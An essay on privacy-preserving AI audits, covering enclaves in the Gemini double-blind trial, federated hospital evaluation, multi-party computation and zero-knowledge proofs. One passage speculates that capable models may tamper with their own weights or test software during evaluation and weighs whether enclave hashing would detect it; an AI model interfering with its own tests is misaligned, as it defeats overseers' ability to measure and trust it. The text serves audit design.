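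The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and calling it "frontier-class" seems generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview to 17 June 2025, more than 14 months before the announcement. By then Google DeepMind had released a newer model in the same line, described in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. The older model's weights were still secret, but losing them would have harmed Google much less than losing those of its best model.

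Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and evaluation code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One side rents a GPU enclave and starts it with the agreed software, including PySyft.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on. If the model has a standard interface, the owner can simply name it.
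5. Each side uploads its real files and its code, with any secret passages redacted.
6. Each side reads the other's redacted code and approves it. The enclave confirms that the redacted passages use only functions from an agreed list.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to whichever side they have chosen.

In 2024, the secret files stayed on their owners' servers until both sides had approved the code. In this version, they are already in the enclave when the review starts. No code can run without approval, but a long disagreement over it would leave both sides' secrets on a machine that someone might attack. Uploading the code first and the files after approval would avoid this.

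The enclave was one virtual machine on Google Cloud, with an Intel processor using TDX and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Even this short description lets a reader estimate the model's maximum size. If Google stored each weight in 16 bits and kept them all on the GPU, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite has at most about 40 billion weights. Model owners can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026).

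AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its staff then graded. The diagram in *Double Blind Evals* shows the evaluator receiving only aggregate scores, but in this trial AVERI's staff saw the individual responses. This was probably a small risk for Google, since anyone who pays for Gemini's API can read its responses, and Google could check the evaluation code for attempts to smuggle out weights before approving the code.

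AILuminate normally uses a group of specially tuned models to grade responses. If these had run in the enclave, the enclave could have released only totals, but they would have taken up memory and both sides would have had to approve more code.

Neither *Double Blind Evals* nor the announcements from Google DeepMind and OpenMined give a score, the number of prompts or how long the evaluation took. Isaac and colleagues, who wrote Google DeepMind's announcement, refer readers to the technical paper for "our methodology and findings", but the paper has no findings about how safely Gemini behaved. The following month, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that outside evaluators' access produces useful results. For this trial, publishing the share of unsafe responses for each type of hazard would have been a good start, and would not have revealed any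 prompts.

### What AVERI had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses that make this less certain, none of which appears in the announcement.

The most serious limitation is that AVERI knowingly accepted some proprietary code for running Gemini that it could not inspect or check against the list of permitted functions. This code needed the prompts in readable form for Gemini to answer them. If it could also open a network connection, it could have sent the prompts to Google.

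It may have had no such connection, because Google's model server communicated over Unix domain sockets, which link programs on the same machine, and so may not have needed a network. But a program that doesn't need a network connection may still be able to open one. A sandbox like the one Schnabl and colleagues built would have protected AVERI better, because the hidden code could not have sent data out, whatever it contained. Trask and colleagues do not say whether the trial used such a sandbox.

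The second weakness is that AVERI could not rebuild Confidential Space, the Google system on which the enclave ran, to confirm the measurements that Google publishes for it. The source code of its operating system is public, and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires private signing keys.

Third, Google's services signed and verified the trial's attestation report, so AVERI had to trust them. By contrast, in Trask and colleagues' general account of enclaves, each participant does its own verification and nobody has to trust a central service.

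A small unchecked part can undermine an otherwise sound enclave. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports 28 issues in Meta's enclave system for WhatsApp, eight of them high-severity. In one, the enclave loaded configuration files after taking the measurement that users' devices check. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a line that made the enclave load malicious code, and the measurement would still have matched. Google also sent security configurations into its enclave during start-up, and *Double Blind Evals* does not say whether the attestation covered them.

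### When the model owner runs the cloud

Google filled several roles in the Gemini trial that different companies had filled in 2024.

| | 2024 trial | Gemini trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | Anthropic (with GPT-2 as a stand-in) | Google |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft | Google |
| Attestation service | Microsoft and Nvidia | Google |
| Code that ran the model | Public | Google's, partly hidden |
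| Processor | AMD | Intel |
| GPU | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Software that coordinated the trial | OpenMined | OpenMined |

In the Gemini trial, Google might have been able to read AVERI's prompts without help from the chip makers, Intel and Nvidia, which an enclave is supposed to prevent. Google's attestation service could have signed a false statement that an ordinary, unprotected machine was a genuine enclave running the agreed software. If AVERI relied on Google's signature alone, it would then have sent its prompts to a machine that Google could read.

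Google also had physical access to the server, which is the kind of access that attacks such as TEE.fail need.

There is no sign that Google did any of this, and it had little to gain. It would have obtained some prompts for testing an old model, while risking the trust of every cloud customer that relies on the same attestation service. Test questions are more likely to leak by accident, through a server's logs. The enclave prevents such leaks well as long as nothing can leave it, because anything the server writes becomes unreadable when the enclave shuts down. The guarantee therefore protects well against carelessness at Google but much less against deliberate cheating.

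That makes the arrangement less suitable for the more sensitive uses that Isaac and colleagues foresee, such as cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies. If Google saw a government agency's secret questions about cyberattacks, the agency could lose more than AVERI would have, and Google could learn more from them.

The participants' argument for accepting the arrangement relies largely on the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that no software, including the cloud provider's, can read the encryption keys, and they leave the remaining weaknesses for future work. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had argued that either party could host an enclave on its own cloud, because attestation removes the need to trust the host. But they added that anyone who relies on an attestation service must trust the company that runs it. In the Gemini trial, the company that hosted the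 enclave also ran the attestation service.

Trask and colleagues do not record why AVERI agreed, but its decision may be explained by its general approach. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that AVERI's goal for pilot audits is "to go from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", and a first trial with known flaws fits that goal. Google's ordinary API, the obvious alternative, would also have protected the prompts less.

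If the enclave ran in another company's cloud, Google would no longer control the server, but it would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines, where someone with physical access could attack them in the same way. Google would probably refuse to do that with its best model. The 2024 trial could easily use a third company's cloud because a leak of GPT-2 would not have mattered.

An easier improvement would be for AVERI to check the chip makers' signatures itself. Google could also commission an outside review of the whole arrangement. It has already commissioned the security firm NCC Group to review parts of Private AI Compute, a separate service that processes data from phones in Google's cloud (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025).

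OpenMined is the participant best placed to act as a neutral party, but it has ties to Google. Google was an early funder of PySyft, and Andrew Trask, the first author of *Double Blind Evals*, lists both OpenMined and Google as affiliations. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, and the rest belong to organisations that took part. Anyone can inspect PySyft's code, which helps, but an evaluator would learn more from an outsider's attempt to steal the prompts.

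### The cost of reaching agreement

Trask and colleagues say that the main obstacle to double-blind evaluation is no longer computation but the human work of legal agreements and code review. They are probably right, though the only published timing is weak evidence. Discussion took up 96% of the 28 minutes in the 2024 trial partly because there was so little to compute. Running thousands of questions through a large model could take hours, and 27 minutes of discussion would be a small part of that total.

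The preparation left out of the 28 minutes is better evidence than the figure itself. Before the call, each organisation had to set up a cluster of machines and change firewall rules so that the servers could connect. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had planned to judge the trial partly by how long each organisation took to gather its internal approvals, but they give no figure for this. OpenMined lists other practical problems from its years of trials, such as what to do when organisations update their software at different times or want different security rules on a shared machine. For the Gemini trial, it thanks Google's legal, security and engineering staff, so the work involved several departments.

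*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who worked alongside OpenMined's engineers, treats enclave evaluation between organisations as a governance problem. Two organisations that can each veto an evaluation also have to understand it well enough to negotiate and agree. On the 2024 call, participants said that the process exposed too much technical detail. They wanted something like the browser padlock icon, which shows that a website's connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Trask and colleagues had the same goal in 2026.

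The comparison with a padlock is limited because a browser makes the same check on every website, whereas an auditor may write new code for each evaluation, and someone on the other side has to decide whether that code is safe. An icon could confirm that the enclave is running the approved code, but people would still have to approve that code first. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues want future research to find ways around the half-hour process, but each side uses that time to check what will happen to its secrets.

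The two sides could save time by reviewing one general evaluation program and recording its hash. The auditor could then change the questions as often as it liked without another code review, provided the program treated them only as text to send to the model. The retailer's second dialect audit would take its lawyers and engineers much less time than the first.

### Larger models and internal access

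AVERI tested a model that ran on one GPU, and it judged only the model's responses. A demonstration in June 2026 examined the internal activations of a much larger model, GLM-5.1. But GLM-5.1's weights are public, so no owner had to trust the enclave to keep them secret.

Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the demonstration with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave computing. McCann-Sayles and Verma write on Tinfoil's website that GLM-5.1 has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The evaluator used vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. Pour Demain's design also covers steering the model's activations and computing gradients, with controls on what data leaves the enclave. An auditor would get much of the white-box access that Casper and colleagues want, but would not receive the weights.

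The demonstration also produced some of the first published measurements of what an enclave adds to this kind of work:

| | Enclave protection off | Enclave protection on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mode | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Slow mode, without vllm-lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Slow mode, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

McCann-Sayles and Verma give the overhead for GLM-5.1 as 33–38%. But they also list increases for GLM-5.1 of 6.7% in normal mode and 33.4% with vllm-lens, so the 38% and the times in the table apparently come from a different model.

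Generating one token takes hundreds of GPU operations, and the processor has to send the GPU an instruction for each one. To save time, the software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction per token. The code that vllm-lens uses to copy activations can't run during a replay, so the software has to use the slow mode, which issues the operations one at a time. In an enclave, the link between the processor and the GPU is encrypted, which adds a delay that builds up over the hundreds of instructions sent for each token.

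The percentages understate the slowdown for an auditor because they compare the slow mode inside the enclave with the slow mode outside it. Reading activations inside the enclave took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the 0.445 seconds that ordinary use of the same model took outside it. Most of the difference comes from the slow mode, which an auditor would need for vllm-lens even without an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest using the slow mode only for the layers the auditor wants to inspect and replaying the rest.

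More capable models may also interfere with their own tests. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could prevent this. If a model altered its weights or the software around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt immediately. This seems too optimistic, because they say the enclave hashes each layer of software as it loads, so a later change would not alter the signed hash. To detect such a change, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software throughout the test, using a program that the model could not reach.

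## Testing models on data held by hospitals and other third parties

An enclave can hold the retailer's chatbot and the auditor's questions, but some audits need data that neither side has. The retailer may not know which dialect its customers speak at home. A company that sells software for reading brain scans usually doesn't know what happened to the patients. OpenMined gives as examples a film recommendation that makes someone lose a night's sleep and a picture that makes a teenager skip dinner. The streaming service and the social network have no record of these effects.

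OpenMined compares this to the stages of a drug trial. Asking a model prepared questions is like testing a drug in the laboratory, and a later stage measures whether people who took the drug got better. The comparison slightly overstates what audits can show, because drug trials usually assign the drug at random. People who watch films at midnight may sleep badly anyway, so matching viewing records with sleep records would not show that the recommendations caused the poor sleep.

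The traditional way to combine data from several holders is to give it all to an organisation that everyone trusts. OpenMined points out that a firm expert enough to look after data from both a bank and a hospital probably works in banking or health care, and so has a conflict of interest. Each additional data holder makes a suitable firm harder to find. *Blind Justice* (2018), a proposal for checking a model's fairness on encrypted data, notes that people may fear a hack even if they trust the firm, and that the model's owner would have to hand over the model too.

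### Sending the model to the hospital

Hospitals that share patient records risk lawsuits and breaches of privacy law, and they pay to prepare the data while the software company may make most of the money. Federated evaluation sends the model to the hospital and tests it there, so the records stay in place. MedPerf, a free platform from the MLCommons consortium, coordinates these tests for medical AI.

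*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how this testing works. A committee, which might include doctors, regulators and patthe patients' groups, chooses a clinical task. It decides which patients to include, how doctors should label the patients' records and how to score the models. It then publishes software for preparing the data and calculating the scores, packaged in containers so that it runs the same way on different computers. Each developer puts its model in a container too.

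At each hospital, staff run the preparation software, which converts the records to a common format and checks for corrupted files. Doctors label the records with the correct answers. The hospital then downloads the models, runs them on its own computers and compares their predictions with the doctors' labels. Staff review the scores and decide whether to upload them. MedPerf's central server keeps the scores and a log of who ran what, but never receives the records.

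The models don't need a network connection while they run, so a hospital can disconnect the machine and be fairly sure no scans are leaving it. The hospital's right to withhold its scores is a bigger problem, because the published results may leave out the worst ones. A hospital has less reason than the software company to hide a bad result, but it might if its own researchers built the model.

### The brain tumour trial

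MedPerf's largest early test was the 2022 Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, which ran 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*. The models outlined the parts of a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, on MRI scans. Five teams entered models for this task, and the organisers added 36 from an earlier competition, BraTS. The sites had 2,625 test cases between them, compared with 570 in the organisers' central test set. Twenty-four of the 32 sites had contributed no training data.

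The main score, the Dice coefficient, measures how far the model's outline overlaps with the doctor's:

DSC = 2|Y ∩ Ŷ| / (|Y| + |Ŷ|),

where Y is the set of points the doctor marked as tumour and Ŷ is the set the model marked. If each marks 100 points and 80 of them coincide, the score is 0.8. Perfect agreement scores 1, and two doctors who outline the same tumours score about 0.83 on average.

The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most sites but did worse at others. Even at hospitals that had supplied training data, it failed badly on individual patients. For instance, it mistook signs of other diseases for swelling around the tumour and missed small growths separate from the main one. Scores varied much more between sites than between the leading models at any one site. A hospital choosing among those models would therefore learn more by testing one on its own patients than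 by reading the ranking.

Setting up the software at every site was a bigger difficulty than computing time. It took weeks, because the organisers had to fix faults by email, log files and video calls on computers they could not use themselves. Five sites never managed to run all 41 models. Running them all on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single GPU, or about 75 seconds per model and patient.

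### Protecting the model from the hospital

Federated evaluation gives every hospital a copy of the model. Researchers in a competition may accept this, but the owner of a valuable proprietary model is unlikely to send its weights to 32 hospitals. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge the risk of sharing a model and add that someone who has it might be able to reconstruct some of its training data, which could expose another hospital's patients. In 2023, they listed model protection as in development.

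Karargyris and colleagues also suggest a way to test models such as GPT-4 that are available only through an API. The container would hold a small program that forwards the hospital's data to the API. This protects the weights, but the records leave the hospital in a form that the API's operator can read. They expect hospitals to accept this if the operator guarantees compliance with health-privacy law.

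An enclave protects both the model and the data better. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in August 2026 that MedPerf could now run in Google's Confidential Space, on the same type of machine as the Gemini trial. Hospitals cannot see the model's code, and neither Google nor the other participants can see the patient data. Brain tumour researchers from the FeTS initiative are already using the system. Trask and colleagues cite this work as a precedent for their own trial because it evaluated encrypted imaging models.

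In exchange, the hospital has to send its scans in encrypted form to a Google data centre, whereas under the original design they never left the building. Their privacy now depends on Intel's and Nvidia's hardware, and on nobody at Google attaching a device like those used in the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks. Google is a more neutral host here than it was in the Gemini trial, as long as the model being tested isn't Google's own.

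Mitchell reports that the system proves it is running approved code before it receives any patient data. The hospital can't read the model's code, so it would also need a sandbox around the model, as in Schnabl and colleagues' design.

Mitchell also mentions a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% accurate at another. The article doesn't say how many patients each figure covers or whether the test ran in an enclave, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the example. But Zenk and colleagues' results make a large gap between sites believable.

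### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data or relying on special hardware. Each party splits its secret number into random-looking pieces called shares, and the parties compute on the shares.

Suppose two hospitals want to tell an auditor how many tumours a model missed in total, but not how many it missed at each hospital. Hospital A counted 12 missed tumours and hospital B counted 30. They do all their arithmetic modulo 100, meaning they add or subtract 100 until each result is between 0 and 99.

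1. A picks a random number, say 71, and keeps it. It sends B the difference, 12 − 71 = −59, which becomes 41.
2. B picks a random number, say 88, and sends it to A. It keeps the difference, 30 − 88 = −58, which becomes 42.
3. A adds the two numbers it now holds: 71 + 88 = 159, which becomes 59. B does the same: 41 + 42 = 83.
4. Both send their sums to the auditor, who adds them: 59 + 83 = 142, which becomes 42.

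The answer is right, since 12 + 30 = 42. B learned nothing about A's count from the number 41, because A's random choice made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely. *SecP-Tuning* (2025), which applies this kind of cryptography to adapting language models, describes the same method for two-party addition.

The total can still reveal a hospital's figure. If the auditor announces a total of 42, hospital A can subtract its own 12 and learn that hospital B's figure is 30. With three or more hospitals, the total reveals much less, unless all but one of them share their figures with each other.

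### An error rate by group

The dialect audit needs multiplication as well as addition. Suppose the retailer knows which customers got an unsatisfactory answer, and a survey company knows which of them speak Jamaican English at home. For customer i, let eᵢ be 1 if the answer was unsatisfactory and 0 if not, and let gᵢ be 1 if the customer speaks Jamaican English and 0 if not. The group's error rate is

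Σ eᵢgᵢ / Σ gᵢ.

The product eᵢgᵢ is 1 only for Jamaican English speakers who got an unsatisfactory answer, so the top line is the number of those customers. But the retailer holds e and the survey company holds g, and neither is allowed to see the other's list.

A standard trick is to prepare three numbers in advance, a, b and c, where a and b are random and c = ab. The retailer and the survey company each hold a share of all three, but neither knows the numbers themselves. A helper can hand out the shares, or the two companies can generate them with more cryptography. For each customer, the companies then reveal only d = e − a and f = g − b. Since a and b are random, d and f disclose nothing about e and g. The product follows from ordinary algebra:

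eg = (a + d)(b + f) = c + db + fa + df.

Both companies know d and f, so each can work out its share of the right-hand side from its shares of a, b and c. For example, if e = g = 1, a = 37 and b = 52, again modulo 100, then c is 24, d is 64 and f is 49. The right-hand side is 24 + 3,328 + 1,813 + 3,136 = 8,301, which becomes 1, as it should. The companies need a new a, b and c for each customer, because reusing them would reveal whether two customers had the same values.

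The companies add up their shares for all the customers and send the totals to the auditor. In the earlier example, 80 of the 200 customers who write in Jamaican English got unsatisfactory answers, as did 15,000 of all 50,000 customers. From those four totals, the auditor would calculate error rates of 40% for the group and about 30% for everyone else, without learning anything about a particular customer.

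The two companies first have to put their customer records in the same order. Ordinary matching by email address would show the survey company who shops with the retailer, but cryptographic matching can prevent that. The retailer could still enter false values, just as it could doctor its chat logs.

If no outside company has the group labels, customers could supply their own in encrypted form, as *Blind Justice* proposes. The audit would then depend on enough of them agreeing. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) studies whether users would accept such a system. Volunteers may also differ from those who refuse. If the customers the chatbot served worst no longer trust the retailer enough to take part, the audit will underestimate the gap.

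### What the cryptography costs

The calculation above takes little computation because the chatbot has already answered the customers, so each customer requires only one multiplication. Running the model itself on shares takes much more. *PrivFair* (2022), a software library for fairness audits, handles this case, in which one party has the model and the other has the test data. Its example outputs one figure for men (0.24) and one for women (0.19). Most of the extra running time comes from getting the model's predictions without exposing the model or the data.

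*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) measured the resources needed to test several models in three setups: an ordinary machine run by a trusted third party, an enclave with an H100 GPU, and multi-party computation between two machines with an H100 each. The last column here is the total traffic in the multi-party version divided by the number of test samples.

| Model | Trusted third party | Enclave | Multi-party computation | Data exchanged per sample |
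|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (photographs) | 0.00055 s | 0.00058 s | 0.329 s | 0.3 GB |
| BERT-Base (sentences) | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.322 s | 0.8 GB |
| Airavata (Hindi text) | 0.00832 s | 0.00845 s | 12.157 s | 15 GB |
| Llama 2 7B (English text) | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.269 s | 39 GB |

For Llama 2, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while multi-party computation took about 230 times as long as the ordinary machine. Rajore and colleagues call multi-party computation "tractable", which was true for their test, since the 5,153 text passages would take about 17 hours at 12 seconds each.

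But the two machines also had to exchange about 199,000 gigabytes over a 24-gigabit connection. Over a one-gigabit connection, the same traffic would take between 9 and 18 days, depending on how evenly it was split between the two directions. The model also had to supply only the last word of each passage in this test. A chatbot's 100-token answer takes about 100 such steps, or 20 minutes at this speed, so answering the auditor's 400 questions would take more than five days. Software that reuses work from one step to the next would reduce this time.

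Researchers have kept trying to make multi-party computation faster. *Comet* (2025), for example, tries to speed up private language models by predicting which activations will be zero and skipping them. For now, multi-party computation looks much more practical for joining tables of results or running small models than for testing a large chatbot.

Medical imaging may be a good use for two-party computation, because image models can be small. *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues) investigates a system that uses this method to run a vendor's model on a hospital's images. A third of a second per image, the time for VGG16, would be quite acceptable. The brain tumour models would take far longer, since they process four three-dimensional scans per patient and the top-ranked entry combined ten networks.

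The method needs no special hardware, but both sides have to know the model's architecture, whereas an enclave can hide it. The fastest systems, including the one Rajore and colleagues used, also assume that everyone follows the procedure, though other systems do not.

### The agreement between NIST and OpenMined

In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will use PySyft and later OpenMined software to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. The announcement reports no results. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

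One intended subject, whether AI makes workers more productive, depends on data held by third parties. An AI company can see how often an employee uses its chatbot, but only the employer knows whether that employee got more done. Employers may be as reluctant as hospitals to hand over such records, and they would have to agree on what counts as productive before anyone could combine their figures.

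### What real records add, and how they mislead

Testing on records from ordinary hospitals with different scanners and patients revealed that the best tumour models did worse at particular hospitals, which a public benchmark would not have shown. But a benchmark's users can look at its questions and notice that an answer is wrong, which they can't do with federated evaluation.

After the FeTS challenge, 16 of the 32 sites were able to share cases with the organisers. One organiser looked through 1,201 of them and found major labelling errors in 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or very roughly drawn, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases, the label marked blood as active tumour, probably because both look bright on one type of scan.

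Zenk and colleagues removed the faulty cases, and the results did not change significantly. They think this may be because the training data contains similar mistakes. A model that has learned to mark blood as tumour will score well when the test label contains the same mistake, so the stable results don't show that the faulty labels were harmless.

The way hospitals made their labels could have further inflated the models' scores. To save time, many sites started from outlines drawn by a group of models trained on the BraTS data, which their neuroradiologists then corrected. The models under test had been trained on the same data. If a neuroradiologist left a mistake in an outline, a tested model that made the same mistake would have scored higher for it. An auditor could measure this effect by asking doctors to label a random sample of scans from scratch.

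Labels can also differ between sites even when nobody has made a mistake. Doctors disagree about where the core of a tumour ends, because parts of it can look like the swollen tissue around it. If one hospital includes these ambiguous parts in the core and another leaves them out, the same model will score differently at each. The auditor, who would see only the scores, might attribute the difference to the model.

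Some labelling faults can be detected remotely. Zenk and colleagues ranked cases by how well the label agreed with a strong model's outline, and the lowest fifth contained 54.4% of the major labelling errors. A hospital could run this check itself and have a doctor review only the flagged cases. It should not simply delete them, because many could be correctly labelled cases where the model genuinely failed, which the audit is meant to find. If the ranking covered the same 1,201 cases, only 68 of the about 240 cases in the lowest fifth had faulty labels.

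Rajore and colleagues suggest spot checks for private test sets, which might also suit patient records. The data holder publishes a commitment to every record, the auditor picks some at random, and the holder reveals only those. If fewer than 95% of the records are sound, the chance that 100 random ones all pass is less than 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). A much smaller sample would often be enough. At the FeTS error rate of 10.4%, checking 20 cases would give an inspector an 89% chance of finding at least one bad label. In a hospital, the inspector could be an outside doctor bound by confidentiality. The evaluation program would also have to check the records against the commitments, or the hospital could show the inspector good records and run the test on others.

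Error rates are harder to measure for small groups. If a hospital has 50 suitable patients and five of them belong to a minority, one missed tumour changes that group's error rate by 20 percentage points. Combining 32 such hospitals would give a group of 160, and the hospitals could add up their counts using secret shares, without publishing their own figures.

Pooling can create a gap between groups that exists at no single hospital. Suppose a model misses 10% of tumours at a hospital with new scanners and 30% at one with old scanners, whatever the patient's ethnicity. If 90 of 100 Black patients go to the hospital with old scanners and 90 of 100 white patients go to the other, the pooled miss rates are 28% for Black patients and 12% for white patients. The model does miss more tumours in Black patients, but the remedy is probably better scanners, or a model that works with old ones. To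 identify the scanners as the cause, the auditor needs the counts for each group at each hospital, which are the small numbers that pooling was meant to avoid.

The auditor would also need to know about the scanners. Zenk and colleagues write that they had too little information about the patients and their scans to explain why models did worse at some sites. Hospitals often withhold such details to protect privacy. The committee that designs an evaluation could ask each hospital in advance to record the scanner model and the patient's age group. It could then have the program return error rates for each scanner model and age group, with minimum group sizes or added noise to protect individuals.

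## Proving an evaluation result with zero-knowledge proofs

A hospital or retailer that runs an agreed test on its own computers can still report a false score. An enclave prevents this only as long as nobody has broken the chip. A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. A retailer, for example, publishes a commitment to its chatbot's weights, runs the test, and attaches the proof, a file that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. If the proof passes, the committed weights produced the reported answers. The checker learns nothing else about the weights.

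### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the owner first has to express everything the model does in those terms. Rounding is a simple example. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, prove that a/c rounds to b by having the owner supply b and a remainder r such that

2a + c = 2c × b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c.

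To round 7/4, the owner sets a = 7 and c = 4. Then b = 2 and r = 2 satisfy the equation, because 14 + 4 = 16 + 2. If the owner claimed that the answer was 1, the remainder would have to be 10, which is too large.

Some operations, such as exponentials, don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the owner shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. In *NanoZK* (2026), using 16-bit tables did not measurably change a language model's predictions.

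A single pass through GPT-2 involves more than 100 million multiplications, far too many to check one at a time. The owner therefore encodes the equations as polynomials, so that all the equations hold only if two polynomials are identical. Different polynomials can agree at only a few points. For instance, x² + 3x + 2 and x² + 4x + 2 agree only at x = 0. If the checker picks x at random from an enormous range and the two values match, the polynomials are almost certainly the same.

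This works only if the owner commits to the polynomials before learning x. In practice, both sides calculate x by hashing the commitment, so any change to the polynomials also changes x. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts the chance of a false proof passing at about one in 10³¹ per try. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the owner also mixes in random numbers that disguise the values the checker sees. Without them, the proof would still be convincing but would leak private information.

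The proof uses modular arithmetic, as the hospitals' secret shares do, which gives a dishonest owner another way to cheat. Modulo 100, 60 + 60 is 20, so an equation can hold in the proof but be false in ordinary arithmetic. Solberg's system works modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion and limits the size of every intermediate value so that no calculation wraps round.

### One proof for each answer

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied zero-knowledge proofs to whole evaluations. They used zkSNARKs, which are short zero-knowledge proofs that need no back-and-forth between the prover and the verifier. Their software converts a model into a circuit, the full list of equations for one run. A setup step then produces a large proving key, which the owner uses to make proofs, and a small verification key, which anyone can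 use to check them.

The owner runs the model on each test question in the usual way and records the input, the output and a hash of the weights. It then makes a proof from each record. Every proof contains the hash, so the owner can't answer the easy questions with one model and the hard ones with a better one.

Each token a language model writes requires a proof. But the prover can wait until the model has finished answering. The whole text exists by then, so different computers can generate proofs for different tokens at the same time.

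The owner also has to turn the separate proofs into a score. The method that takes the least computation is to publish them all with the model's outputs and let readers calculate whatever scores they want. South and colleagues point out that this allows checks the owner never intended. For example, if a company published its model's overall accuracy at recognising faces, a reader could use the outputs to find that accuracy is much higher for white men. However, a competitor could also train a copycat model on the outputs.

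Alternatively, the owner can make one more proof that all the separate proofs are valid and that the score follows from them, then publish only the score. This hides the outputs, but someone has to check the code that calculates the score, and the auditor can't break the result down afterward. For the dialect audit, the bundle of outputs seems better because the auditor could read and grade the chatbot's answers itself, and the retailer would lose little, since any customer can already collect answers from the chatbot.

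Proving an evaluation result this way was not practical for a real chatbot in 2024. South and colleagues needed 0.3 seconds to prove one run of a small network, but 2,781 seconds for a language model with 250,000 parameters, whose proving key took up 219 GB. At that speed, one computer would have needed more than three days to prove a 100-token answer from that language model, which is too small to be useful.

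### Proving training, and any agreed calculation

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues went further and proved how a model was trained. In their system, ZKAudit, the owner publishes a commitment to every training example, and a public source of random numbers fixes the order in which the model sees them. For each batch of examples, the owner proves that it computed the weight update correctly. The chain of proofs ends at a commitment to the final weights.

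The auditor can then send any function of the data and the weights, and the owner returns the result with a proof. The function might search the training data for copyrighted works or check whether a recommender system suppresses certain posts.

The whole audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network with multi-party computation, including protection against cheating, could require up to 5 petabytes of traffic, at a cost of $450,000. Each extra bit of precision roughly doubled the proving time, so proving one training step on one image took 47.5 seconds at the lowest precision they list and 328.3 seconds with three more bits.

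ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, which some owners keep secret. It also doesn't detect poisoned data. If someone had added thousands of curt replies to Jamaican English to the chatbot's training set, the proof would still correctly confirm that the chatbot was trained on that set.

The second half of ZKAudit could also fix a weakness in OpenMined's basic workflow, where the owner can deposit any number as the answer to a question about its logs. If the retailer had committed to each day's log, it could prove that the reported dialect gap came from those logs and the agreed code. The noise for differential privacy could come from a seed that combines a number the retailer committed to earlier with one the auditor supplies. The retailer then couldn't keep regenerating the noise until it liked the result, and the auditor couldn't subtract the noise. The proof would still pass if the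 retailer had left conversations out of a log before committing to it.

Proving that a large language model was trained as claimed still takes far too much computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) cites a system that needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image model, and language models train for many thousands of steps. The paper proposes proving something about the finished model instead of its training.

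In their procedure, the auditor first chooses what to measure, and the owner commits to the weights θ. Only then does the auditor reveal the test texts, so the owner can't adjust the weights to suit them. The owner proves the value of a measure such as

v = L(θ; S₀) − L(θ; S₁),

where L is the model's loss, or how badly it predicts a text, and S₀ and S₁ are texts for two groups.

The dialect auditor could write one good answer to a complaint and pair it with the complaint in two dialects. If L counts only the tokens of the answer, v measures how much less likely the chatbot is to give that answer when the complaint is in one dialect than when it is in the other. This avoids grading free text inside the proof. But a chatbot might assign a low probability to the auditor's wording and still give a different answer that is equally good, so v is a rougher measure than a person's grading.

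Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the main operations, so a complete proof would take longer.

### How far the cost has fallen

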